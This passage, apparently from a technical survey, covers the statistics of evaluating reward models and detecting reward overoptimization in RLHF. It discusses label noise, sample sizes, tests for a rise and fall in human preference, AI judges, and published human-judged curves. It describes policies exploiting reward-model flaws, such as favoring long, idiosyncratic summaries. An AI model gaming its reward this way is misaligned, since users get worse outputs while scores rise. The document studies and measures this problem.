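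Detecting the smaller gap takes more data. When both reward models judge the same pairs, noise doesn't change how many pairs they disagree on, but it makes the labels less reliable for judging which model is right. The number of test pairs needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is a little more than double at a flip rate e of 0.16.

Inverting the formula also gives an estimate of true accuracy from a noisy score. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, does this with a version for three possible labels. Its annotators agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implies that each chose the true label 83.9% of the time. The model matched annotators 60.3% of the time, and the correction raises its estimated accuracy to 68.9%.

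*TripScore* then divides 68.9% by 83.9% and describes the result as 82.1% of the human ceiling. The ratio fairly compares the model with one annotator, but a corrected score can reach 100%, so 83.9% isn't its ceiling. The paper also checks its noise model against the rate at which all three annotators agree. Pairwise agreement almost entirely determines that rate, so the match is weak evidence that errors are uniform.

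All these corrections assume that label errors and reward-model errors are independent on any given pair. If they are, a reward model that is right more than half the time always appears less accurate than it is. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result, that accuracy against aggregated human labels gives a lower bound on true accuracy.

Independence can fail because people and reward models both struggle with close pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a test set are clear and have perfectly reliable labels, while the other half are close and have labels no better than coin flips. The measured accuracy gap between two reward models equals the true gap if they differ only on the clear pairs, but is zero on average if they differ only on the close ones. The factor 1 − 2e is wrong in both cases, and the average flip rate can't be used to tell them apart because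 it is the same in both.

Mistakes that raters share are a more serious problem because they inflate the reward model's measured accuracy. The model learns these mistakes from the training labels and is then scored as correct for repeating them when similar raters label the test set. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises this concern about evaluating a reward model by the policy it trains. Human approval is used for both training and evaluation, so failures in the two are correlated.

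### What reward models have scored

On news summaries, the larger reward model from Stiennon and colleagues was 66.5% accurate, and raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. That agreement rate allows an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 67% to 79%, so the model may still have had room to improve.

The measured accuracy fits both a flawed reward model and a nearly perfect one, depending on how label noise was spread across pairs. If every pair was equally noisy, each label had a 21% chance of being wrong, and the reward model chose the better summary 78% of the time, about as often as a single rater. If raters were unanimous on a third of pairs and guessed on the rest, the reward model was right on about 99% of the pairs that had a right answer.

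Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If every test label was equally likely to be wrong and the agreement rate was 72%, as in the training data, the true gains were about 1.7 and 2.7 points. When choosing among reward models, the team tested only on labels where raters were confident enough that researchers agreed about 80% of the time. This reduces noise but probably also removes many close pairs.

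*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes a reward model that writes grading criteria for a question and then uses them to score two reports. The model reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 60.8% when GPT-5 wrote the criteria without special training. The paper concludes that its best system has closed most of the gap to the 71.4% ceiling and that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limits.

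Neither conclusion follows. The test labels were majority votes of at least three experts, which are easier to predict than one expert's vote. With 71.4% agreement between individuals, the ceiling for predicting a majority of three is between 71% and 92%, so the gap between the model's accuracy and the ceiling could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. The accuracy also has a standard error of about 2 points, because the test set was a tenth of the 5,651 pairs.

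Tests against public votes gave similar results on a larger scale. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models and AI judges against 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. The best reward model matched visitors' votes 66.6% of the time. A combined group of AI judges had the best result overall, at 68.6%. The top six systems were within about 2 percentage points of each other.

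A ceiling would produce that clustering, but shared weaknesses among the systems could also explain it. The votes don't distinguish between these explanations, because each comparison has only one vote and so provides no agreement rate. Having many votes makes the scores precise, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from the voters.

Noise in the training labels can make a reward model worse, but it doesn't impose the ceiling on accuracy, since a model can average out random errors and learn the majority's preference. Gooding and Mansoor studied which training pairs are most useful. From the comparisons with several raters, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models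 on 1,267 other pairs.

The balanced range produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement pairs produced clearly the least accurate. With that many test pairs, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the top three is less certain than the fourth's last place. The result still suggests that it is a mistake to keep only pairs on which all raters agree. The responses in such pairs often differ in obvious ways, so the reward model learns little from them about finer distinctions.

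The training pairs also changed what the reward models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. For the model trained on high-agreement pairs, the rank correlation was 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.35 with coherence. For the model trained on pairs with a balanced range of agreement, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. Two reward models with similar accuracy can therefore reward different qualities, which matters once a policy starts to optimize them.

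### Tests with reliable answers

Rater disagreement limits measured accuracy less when the test pairs have a correct answer that doesn't depend on one person's preference. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, making it false, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Both of the model's results are far above the 66.5% it achieved on ordinary news summaries, largely because these pairs had clearer answers.

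The edits also showed that the reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model's overall accuracy, which was near the human agreement rate, did not reveal this bias.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a whole benchmark on this principle. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and most items offer one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The method of labeling depends on the area:

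- For precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, a program checks whether the response complies.
- For factual accuracy, two language models judge each response separately, and the team keeps it only if they agree.
- For mathematics, the team takes a majority vote over answers and then checks every item by hand.
- For safety, the team applies detailed written criteria and checks every item by hand.

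A sixth area, Ties, addresses a problem that forced choices create. It asks questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another.

The best reward model at the benchmark's release scored 84.1% overall, ranging from 66.3% on precise instructions to 98.4% on staying on topic. It scored 84.6% on factual accuracy, where each failure means it ranked one to three bad responses above the good one, so its accuracy on individual pairs was between 85% and 95%. A model could not score this high against single labels from raters who agree 66% of the time.

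Curated labels avoid the ceiling because e is close to zero, so measured differences between reward models are almost as large as the true ones. These labels can still contain errors, especially where two language models make the same factual error. They also measure something narrower than human preference. Frick and colleagues built a second test from questions with checkable answers in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Accuracy on this test predicted people's later preferences between trained models less well than accuracy on the noisy Arena votes did. Frick and colleagues attribute this to people not always preferring the correct answer.

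### Why accuracy says little about strong optimization

Even a perfectly labeled test set can miss the errors that cause overoptimization. Accuracy counts all test pairs equally, while optimization favors the responses that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a certain kind of bad response, which the starting policy produces once in 1,000 draws. About 0.2% of ordinary test pairs would include one, so this flaw could lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-n would choose such a response whenever it drew one, which would happen on about 1% of prompts at n = 10, 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

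In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization in a setup without human raters. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the improvement in gold reward from optimizing the proxy, divided by the improvement from optimizing the gold model itself.

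More accurate proxies generally did better. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which usually changes the policy more. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy score were simply the gold score plus independent normal noise, the mild case in which true reward rises more slowly but never falls. They solved the equations numerically, although a simple formula exists. For a proxy with true accuracy p, the share of the proxy gain that is also a gain in gold reward is

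sin²(π(p − ½))

If a reward model's accuracy is 67%, a quarter of the gain is real. At 75% accuracy, half is real, and at 90%, about nine-tenths. Noise in the test labels can badly distort this estimate. A measured accuracy of 70% would suggest 35% of the gain is real, but if 16% of the test labels were flipped, the true accuracy would be 79% and the real share 64%.

The experiments did not always follow this relationship. Gold reward hardly fell under any proxy with one gold model, even at high optimization, but it fell noticeably under nearly every proxy with another, even though some proxies in the two cases had similar accuracies. Independent noise can't explain those declines, and proxy accuracy didn't predict them.

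The choice of test pairs also affects how well accuracy predicts the results of optimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses may be misleading. Yet when Wen and colleagues drew test responses from the model they were optimizing, accuracy didn't consistently predict better. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a good response with a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the policy into the range where most responses are already good.

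Human labels are also least reliable on pairs of outputs from optimized policies. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their optimized policies, their reward models matched raters only 62% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons of this kind. The low accuracy could mean that the reward models had become worse at scoring optimized text or that raters had become noisier, and accuracy alone can't separate the two.

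Later experiments suggest that accuracy is much more useful for light optimization than for heavy optimization. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from standard benchmarks. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. The weakest produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy.

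Frick and colleagues had people judge the final policies, which is unusual. They used nine reward models to label training pairs for the same language model, trained it on each set of labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the policies' rankings better than any other measure they tried. The prediction improved when they scored each reward model mainly by its weakest categories, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. This fits the idea that a policy exploits a reward model's weakest areas. However, DPO learned from a fixed set of responses, so the policy had little chance to search for new errors in the reward model. Nine reward models are also a small sample for comparing many measures.

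*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to improve the accuracy measure by counting errors according to how much damage they would do. Some misranked pairs do no harm during training, and a few even help the policy improve, but ordinary accuracy treats them all as equally bad. Across several model families, the adjusted accuracy usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but in some cases the correlation was still weak.

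## How many human judgments it takes to see a peak

To find the peak, a developer has to have people judge the policy's outputs, because the reward model's accuracy doesn't show where a policy trained on it starts to get worse. Developers usually measure the policy's win rate after different amounts of optimization and look for a rise followed by a fall. Each win rate is estimated from a limited number of judgments, so it contains random error. Near the peak, that error can easily be larger than the differences between win rates.

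### Comparing two policies

The basic task is to tell whether two policies have different win rates against the same reference responses. Researchers usually run a two-sided test at the 5% level, so they wrongly conclude that equally good policies differ 5% of the time. They also usually aim for 80% statistical power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a given size.

Each judgment is a win or a loss, with variance w(1 − w) at a win rate of w, or 0.25 near 50%. With n judgments per policy, the difference between the two measured win rates has a standard error of √(0.5/n). The test requires a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference has to exceed that cutoff by another 0.84 standard errors to pass it 80% of the time. Setting the true difference δ equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

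n = 0.5 × 2.80² / δ² ≈ 3.92 / δ²

For a 5-point difference, n is about 1,570 judgments per policy. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

Rater errors at a flip rate of e multiply the gap between two win rates by 1 − 2e, the same factor that applies to the gap between two reward models' accuracies. The variance of a judgment stays the same when win rates are near 50%, so the number of judgments needed, n, grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². Detecting the 5-point difference then takes about 3,400 judgments per policy at a flip rate of 0.16 and about 6,300 at 0.25.

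If each label is flipped with the same probability e, (1 − 2e)² equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate between raters. This is also Cohen's kappa when raters choose both options equally often. The number of judgments needed is therefore inversely proportional to kappa.

This correction applies only if δ is the difference that error-free raters would show. If the 5 points come from an earlier study's raw win rates, rater errors have already shrunk the difference, and applying the factor would count the noise twice.

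### Why a fall is harder to detect than a rise

Under the best-of-n law that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores, a policy loses a quarter of its peak gain when d, the square root of the KL divergence, reaches 1.5 times its value at the peak. The number of judgments needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so detecting this loss takes 16 times as many judgments as detecting the gain. If the policy gained 10 points of win rate by the peak, detecting the gain takes 392 judgments per policy, and detecting the 2.5-point fall takes about 6,300.

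The table extends this example to other amounts of optimization, for a proxy whose peak is at about n = 150.

| Optimization, as a multiple of the peak's d | Share of the gain lost | Responses drawn per prompt | Judgments per policy, no rater errors | Judgments per policy, flip rate 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1/16 | 1,400 | 100,000 | 217,000 |
| 1.5 | 1/4 | 22,000 | 6,300 | 13,600 |
| 1.75 | 9/16 | 570,000 | 1,240 | 2,700 |
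| 2 | All | 24 million | 392 | 850 |

Optimizing harder makes the fall after the peak much easier to see, but best-of-n soon requires an impractical number of responses per prompt. A proxy that peaks early is more practical to study. If the peak comes at n = 8, for example, the policy loses its whole gain by about n = 330.

These figures are based on a linear relationship between the win rate and the gold score. That is a fair approximation near 50%, but under the Bradley-Terry model the win rate flattens out as it approaches 100%. Detecting a given small drop in a policy's score takes about 1.6 times as many judgments when the policy wins 80% of comparisons as it does near 50%, and 2.8 times as many at 90%. The fall is therefore harder to detect when the reference model is much weaker than the policies.

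Raters can also compare the peak policy directly with the more heavily optimized one. If the two policies' win rates against a shared reference are near 50% and differ by 2.5 points, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the better policy will win about 52.5% of head-to-head comparisons. Detecting that difference from 50% takes about 3,140 judgments, a quarter of the 12,600 needed to compare two separate win rates.

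Some of this reduction disappears because raters find such pairs difficult. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on pairs of summaries from optimized policies and 80% on the easiest pairs. Under uniform flips, that difference doubles the number of judgments needed. A direct comparison would therefore still need only about half as many in total.

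A study that is too small can mislead even when it finds a significant result. With 392 judgments per policy, the chance of detecting the 2.5-point fall is about 10%. The measured fall would have to be at least 7 points to count as significant, so any significant fall would be at least 2.8 times as large as the real one.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 detects it about 30% of the time. Statistically significant results overstate the preference in both cases, and by much more in the smaller study.

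### False peaks

Random error can also create a peak where none exists. If ten equally good checkpoints (versions of a policy saved at different stages of optimization) each receive about 865 judgments, each win rate has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking checkpoint can be expected to score about 2.6 points above the average. There is an 80% chance that this checkpoint is neither the first nor the last, in which case the flat curve will seem to rise and then fall.

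An ordinary significance test will find false peaks too often if the researcher picks the checkpoint after seeing the results. Testing the best of the ten checkpoints against the last one would show a significant fall by chance about 13% of the time, instead of the 2.5% that the test should allow in that direction. The researcher can avoid this by using half the judgments to choose a candidate peak and the other half to compare it with later checkpoints.

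The same selection effect makes a real peak look higher than it is, and the peak's location is even less certain than its height. In the example with a 10-point gain and a peak at n = 150, every policy from about n = 6 to n = 22,000 has a win rate within 2.5 points of the maximum. With standard errors of 1.7 points, almost any of them could have the highest measured win rate.

### Testing for a rise and a fall

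Comparing checkpoints two at a time ignores the shape of the curve. An alternative, common in economics and psychology, is to fit a quadratic to all the data and check whether its curvature is significant. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, showed that this method can produce false positives 100% of the time under realistic conditions. For example, it finds a turning point in the logarithm, which rises ever more slowly but never falls. This is a serious flaw for studies of overoptimization, because the main alternative they have to rule out is that quality levels off without falling. Simonsohn later criticized a study of AI and creativity for the same mistake.

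In *With or Without U?*, Lind and Mehlum (2007) test for a peak by checking the slope at both ends of the data. The fitted curve must rise significantly at the low end and fall significantly at the high end, each by a one-sided test. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the peak's location lies within the range of the data. They calculate the interval with Fieller's method for ratios of estimates because the usual approximation can be very inaccurate in small samples.

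One example is the Kuznets curve, a proposed rise and fall of inequality as countries get richer. In 232 observations from 29 countries, both terms of the quadratic were significant, with t-values of 2.77 and 2.89. The downward slope at the rich end had a t-value of only 1.85, just enough to pass a one-sided test. The peak was close to the end of the data, so the evidence for the fall was much weaker than the evidence for the curvature.

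The test carries over easily to best-of-n, because Gao and colleagues' law for it is quadratic in d. A researcher would regress the win rate on d and d², then test the slopes at the smallest and largest d. For reinforcement learning, d·log d would replace d², and the range would have to start above zero because the formula's slope is infinite there. Lind and Mehlum note that, in large samples, the method also works for models of yes-or-no outcomes, such as a logistic regression on individual votes.

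Simonsohn objects that a test of this kind is valid only if the true curve has the assumed form. The two-lines test instead fits one straight line to low values and another to high values, and requires the two slopes to have opposite signs and each be significant. The lines don't need to match the curve, since each one only estimates the average slope in its region. A software implementation, *twolines*, first fits a smooth curve to find the most extreme point inside the range. It then moves the dividing point to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one, a step Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood".

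Weaker assumptions require many more judgments. For the same 10-point gain, with judgments spread evenly over d from zero to 1.5 times the peak's d, Lind and Mehlum's test with the correct quadratic form needs about 13,000 judgments in total to reach 80% power. The two-lines test needs roughly 100,000, because it has to establish the fall using the average slope past the dividing point, where much of the curve is nearly flat. If the data extend to twice the peak's d, the totals drop to about 2,200 and 6,200.

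Experiments with gold models support the quadratic form for best-of-n, so it is a reasonable basis for planning a study. The study would also test whether human preferences follow that form. A researcher who can optimize far past the peak can use the two-lines test, which doesn't require assuming the quadratic form.

Both tests also need correct standard errors. After Simonsohn published the two-lines test, a reader found a case where it gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier in one part of the range than in the other. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary.

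### When raters differ in taste

If the aim is to estimate what share of users prefer a response, the measured win rate does that directly, and raters in the minority aren't making errors. The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² therefore doesn't apply, and 1,570 judgments per policy are still enough to detect a 5-point difference if they come from a large, representative sample of users.

Collecting more judgments from a small group of raters doesn't remove the error that comes from differences between raters. Suppose the benefit of further optimization varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points. A panel of 16, the number Dubois and colleagues used, would then estimate the average benefit for all users with a standard error of at least 2.5 points, however many comparisons each rater judged. Detecting a 5-point average difference would take more than 30 raters, even with unlimited judgments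 from each.

Differences between groups of users can also hide overoptimization completely. If optimization makes responses longer, half the users might prefer them while the other half like them less. If the policy's win rate rises from 50% to 60% in one half and falls to 40% in the other, its overall win rate stays at 50%, and collecting more judgments only makes that estimate more precise.

Groups of raters may also have peaks at different values of d. If each group's curve follows the best-of-n law and the groups are equally large, the combined curve peaks at the average of the two groups' peak d values, weighted by their b coefficients. With equal b and peaks at d = 1 and d = 3, the combined peak is at d = 2. At that point the first group has lost everything it gained, while the second would still benefit from more optimization. Recruiting a different mix of raters would move the combined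 peak even if the policy stayed the same.

Finding such opposite trends doesn't have to require more judgments. The 392 judgments per policy that are enough to detect a 10-point gain overall are also enough to detect a 10-point rise in one half of the raters and a 10-point fall in the other, because the two trends differ by 20 points. But the researcher has to choose the groups in advance and record which one each rater belongs to. Trying many ways of dividing the raters would produce false differences, just as picking the best of many checkpoints produces false peaks.

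People's preferences also depend on what they want a response for. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024), raters compared three models' summaries of news articles under several instructions. They preferred StableLM's summaries to GPT-4's 21% of the time overall, but 76% of the time when asked which best captured the main details. A study that doesn't state the purpose may combine judgments from raters who are in effect answering different questions.

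### What power studies have found

Most published human evaluations of language systems have been far too small to detect a fall of 2 or 3 points. Card and colleagues surveyed 117 rating-scale comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, raters judged 100 or fewer items, and the most common design collected three ratings per item.

To estimate the power of that design, Card and colleagues measured how much ratings varied between items and between raters in several large datasets. They then simulated many studies with a known difference between systems and counted how often a test detected it. With three raters and 100 items, a typical study reached 80% power only if the difference was at least a fifth of the scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale with 100 items took at least ten ratings per item.

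Even when raters agree closely, a small sample can miss a difference between similar systems. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke reference summaries into single facts and asked raters only whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. Their raters agreed more than those in two earlier datasets. Yet for systems that performed similarly, statistical power was only about 0.20 with 100 articles and about 0.50 with 500. Summarization studies at the time typically used 50 to 100 articles.

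Much of the remaining noise comes from the items, since a system does better on some than on others. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) separated this noise from rater noise in ratings of machine translations. They imagined a perfect rater who always gives a translation the average score that people would give it. Even this rater would need at least 10,000 judgments to reliably tell apart two systems that differ by 1 point on a 100-point scale. In their data, 300 judgments from the perfect rater were worth about 600 from real ones, so eliminating rater noise would only reduce the number of judgments needed by about half.

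Companies that run large evaluations face the same limit. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) analyzed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each based on about 1,200 judgments. For English to French, the evaluations could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points, but the median difference between systems was 1.2 points. Microsoft would have needed at least twice as many judgments for half of the comparisons to be reliable.

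Shaib and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that 50 articles are enough to choose the better of two summarization models. They had raters judge summaries of 100 articles, then repeatedly drew smaller samples and found that samples of 50 always favored the same model as the full set. Their conclusion is plausible when the preference is as strong as the overall one for GPT-4 over StableLM, but one pair of models had a win rate of only 54%. Even with three raters per article, the win rate in a new sample of 50 articles would have a standard error of 4 to 7 percentage points, so the sample would favor the wrong model 16% to 28% of the time.

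Drawing the small samples from the same 100 articles hides this uncertainty, because it treats the result for those articles as the truth. Shaib and colleagues also leave open how much data it takes to measure the strength of a preference, which the search for a peak depends on.

### Spending a fixed budget

A given number of judgments usually goes further with more prompts than with more raters per prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows why. Miller wrote it for automatic tests in which a model answers each question K times, but it also fits human evaluation if each of the K judgments uses a new response and a new rater. The required number of prompts is

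N = 2.80² × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / δ²

where ω² is how much the true difference between the policies varies from prompt to prompt, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the remaining noise in a single judgment of each policy. More judgments per prompt reduce only the remaining noise.

In Miller's example, two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, with no other noise. Miller gives the variance of the difference between their scores, ω², as 1/9 and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. By his own formula, ω² should be 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. Adding a noise variance of 1/6 per model, a value from another of his examples, raises it to about 3,600 questions if each model's answer is judged once. Judging each answer three times instead cuts the number of questions by more than half but raises the total number of judgments by 40%.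 Judging each answer ten times nearly triples the total.

If prompts are expensive, asking several people about each selected response may cost less than adding prompts. Best-of-n at n = 22,000, for example, requires 22,000 responses to every prompt. A study with one rater per prompt also cannot measure agreement between raters, so it is useful to have at least four raters judge a small subset.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that the best balance between items and raters per item depends on the measure. They simulated two models that predict how people rate offensive or toxic comments. When they measured each model's average distance from the human ratings, adding raters per item worked better, and even with 1,000 items it took at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference between the models.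 When they counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, adding items worked better, because small errors in the scores often leave an item's winner unchanged. A win rate also counts winners, so adding prompts probably works better there too, although people in the experiment did not choose between responses.

Using the same prompts for every policy also reduces the number of judgments needed. If two policies tend to do well on the same prompts, part of the random error cancels when a researcher subtracts one result from the other. A correlation of 0.5 between the two policies' error-free verdicts would halve the number of judgments. Rater errors weaken this benefit. If errors flip all verdicts at the same rate and raters agree with each other 73% of the time, the measured correlation drops to 0.23 and the number of judgments falls by only 23%.

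Best-of-n needs even fewer human judgments if the larger pool of responses includes the smaller one. Best-of-200 then picks the same response as best-of-100 on half of the prompts, and nobody has to judge those prompts because the policies tie on them.

When several judgments concern the same prompt, the analysis has to treat them as a group. Treating them as independent overstates how much information they contain and makes false peaks more likely. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping.

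Researchers can also stop collecting judgments once the result is clear. Checking repeatedly with an ordinary test would produce too many false positives, so Wei and colleagues simulated a plan with three checks and a stricter threshold at each. They also dropped comparisons that looked unlikely to show a significant difference. This saved 18% of the judgments at the existing level of power, and was up to 27% more efficient with three times the budget. But much of the saving came from abandoning small differences, and the fall just past a peak is small. A study of overoptimization could stop early on the rise and use the saved judgments to measure the fall.

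### Using AI judges to save human labels

AI judges are much cheaper than human raters, and prediction-powered inference uses them without assuming that they are right. The AI judge gives a verdict on every comparison, and people judge a small random subset. The researcher uses the subset to estimate the AI judge's average error relative to people, then subtracts that error from the AI judge's average over all comparisons.

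The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the AI and human verdicts. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, a study needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as it would without them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

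For human preferences, the reduction in human judgments needed is likely to be smaller still. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human votes from Chatbot Arena 68.34% of the time. If both outcomes are equally common, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which would reduce the number of judgments needed by only 13%. Wei and colleagues estimated a similar benefit for machine translation. In most of their cases, even a perfect automatic metric would make each human judgment only as informative as 1.2 to 1.3 judgments without the metric.

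Rater disagreement also limits how far an AI judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. To halve that number, the judge would have to match individual votes about 85% of the time. If raters agree with each other 73% of the time, no judge can match their votes more than 84% of the time, so the reduction is at most 46%. That maximum could be as low as 21% if the disagreement is concentrated in pairs where raters choose at random.

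*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested several such methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and used human labels for a tenth of those votes. With fewer than 50 human votes, the standard error is at least 7 points, and making each vote as informative as two would reduce it to about 5. That may be precise enough to choose between very different models, but not nearly enough to locate a peak.

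*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that uses earlier votes to choose which pair of models to compare next. Most of these methods require the researcher to choose the comparisons before seeing any results. The adaptive method's inference remains valid even if the assumed model of preferences is wrong. A similar approach could direct more human judgments to the checkpoints around a suspected peak.

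Dropping the human labels is much riskier. Automatic scores contain little random error, so they can pick the better of two systems more reliably than a small human study can. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore, which measures how closely a translation resembles one written by a person, was as accurate on average as 600 human judgments per system. But nobody had optimized the translation systems in that comparison to exploit BERTScore's errors.

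An AI judge can agree with people on most items and still have a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of items can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, ranking models that differ by a percentage point or two would take agreement above 99%. A constant bias would leave the shape of the curve intact, but optimization may change the bias. If the AI judge and the reward model both favor long answers, the judge's scores can keep rising after human preference has started to fall, so researchers would need human labels at every checkpoint, including the most heavily optimized ones.

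## What curves judged by people have shown

Few studies have asked people to judge policies at several levels of optimization. Human preference falls most clearly for policies optimized much further than a developer would normally go. Near the peak in preference, the available studies have had too few judgments to tell a small decline from chance. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, attribute the shortage of human judgments to evaluation being expensive and slow, since people can't score a policy continuously while it trains.

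### Summaries optimized too far

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies against an early, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, raters preferred the policies' summaries much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

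The curve extends to a policy about 250 nats from its starting point. The 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter policies that the team used for its main results were only 18 and 14 nats away. Stiennon and colleagues describe the 250-nat policy's summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, although they still conveyed the rough gist of a post. Even a few raters who don't agree closely can notice a decline like this. About 44 judgments per policy are enough to detect a 30-point fall in win rate.

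Detecting a smaller fall would have taken far more data. To give an idea of the scale, the team's training data for its next reward model includes comparisons between reference summaries and summaries from eight policies optimized against the early reward model. The last column below gives the standard error of a win rate near 50% for each number of comparisons.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Comparisons with reference summaries | Standard error (points) |
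|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.2 | 393 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Best-of-128 | 3.9 | 602 | 2.0 |
| Best-of-256 | 4.5 | 307 | 2.9 |
| Best-of-512 | 5.2 | 52 | 6.9 |
| PPO, penalty 0.10 | 3.8 | 981 | 1.6 |
| PPO, penalty 0.07 | 9.4 | 215 | 3.4 |
| PPO, penalty 0.05 | 19.0 | 208 | 3.5 |

With these numbers, the win rates of the two most optimized PPO policies would have to differ by about 14 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The published curve may be based on more judgments, but detecting even a 5-point drop would take about 1,570 per policy.

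Raters' standards can also change gradually during a study, which could make later policies look better or worse than earlier ones. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same type of comparison, between the starting policy and the reference summaries, in most batches. The starting policy's win rate stayed roughly constant, so drift probably doesn't explain a large fall in measured quality. The number of repeated comparisons limits the precision of this check, and a 2-point drift would be as hard to detect as a 2-point fall in quality.

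The team also tested best-of-n, with n as high as 2,048, using three reward models and ROUGE, an automatic score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference. Judged by raters, ROUGE peaked sooner than any of the reward models and at a much lower win rate, then declined faster. This comparison is more informative than any single curve because the summaries for all four scores came from the same starting policy. The differences must therefore come from the scores or from sampling error, not from policy training.

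Even best-of-2,048 has a KL divergence of only 6.6 nats from the starting policy by the usual formula, but KL divergence isn't comparable between best-of-n and PPO. Proxy reward may be a better scale for comparing human judgments of the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters judged a best-of-n policy and a PPO policy to be about equally good when the two had the same average proxy reward.

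### Question answering and conversation

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) includes a human-judged curve that covers only light optimization. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. The researchers trained it to imitate people doing the same task, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers per question, and raters compared the reward model's highest-scoring answer with an ordinary answer from the imitation model. Ties counted as half a win.

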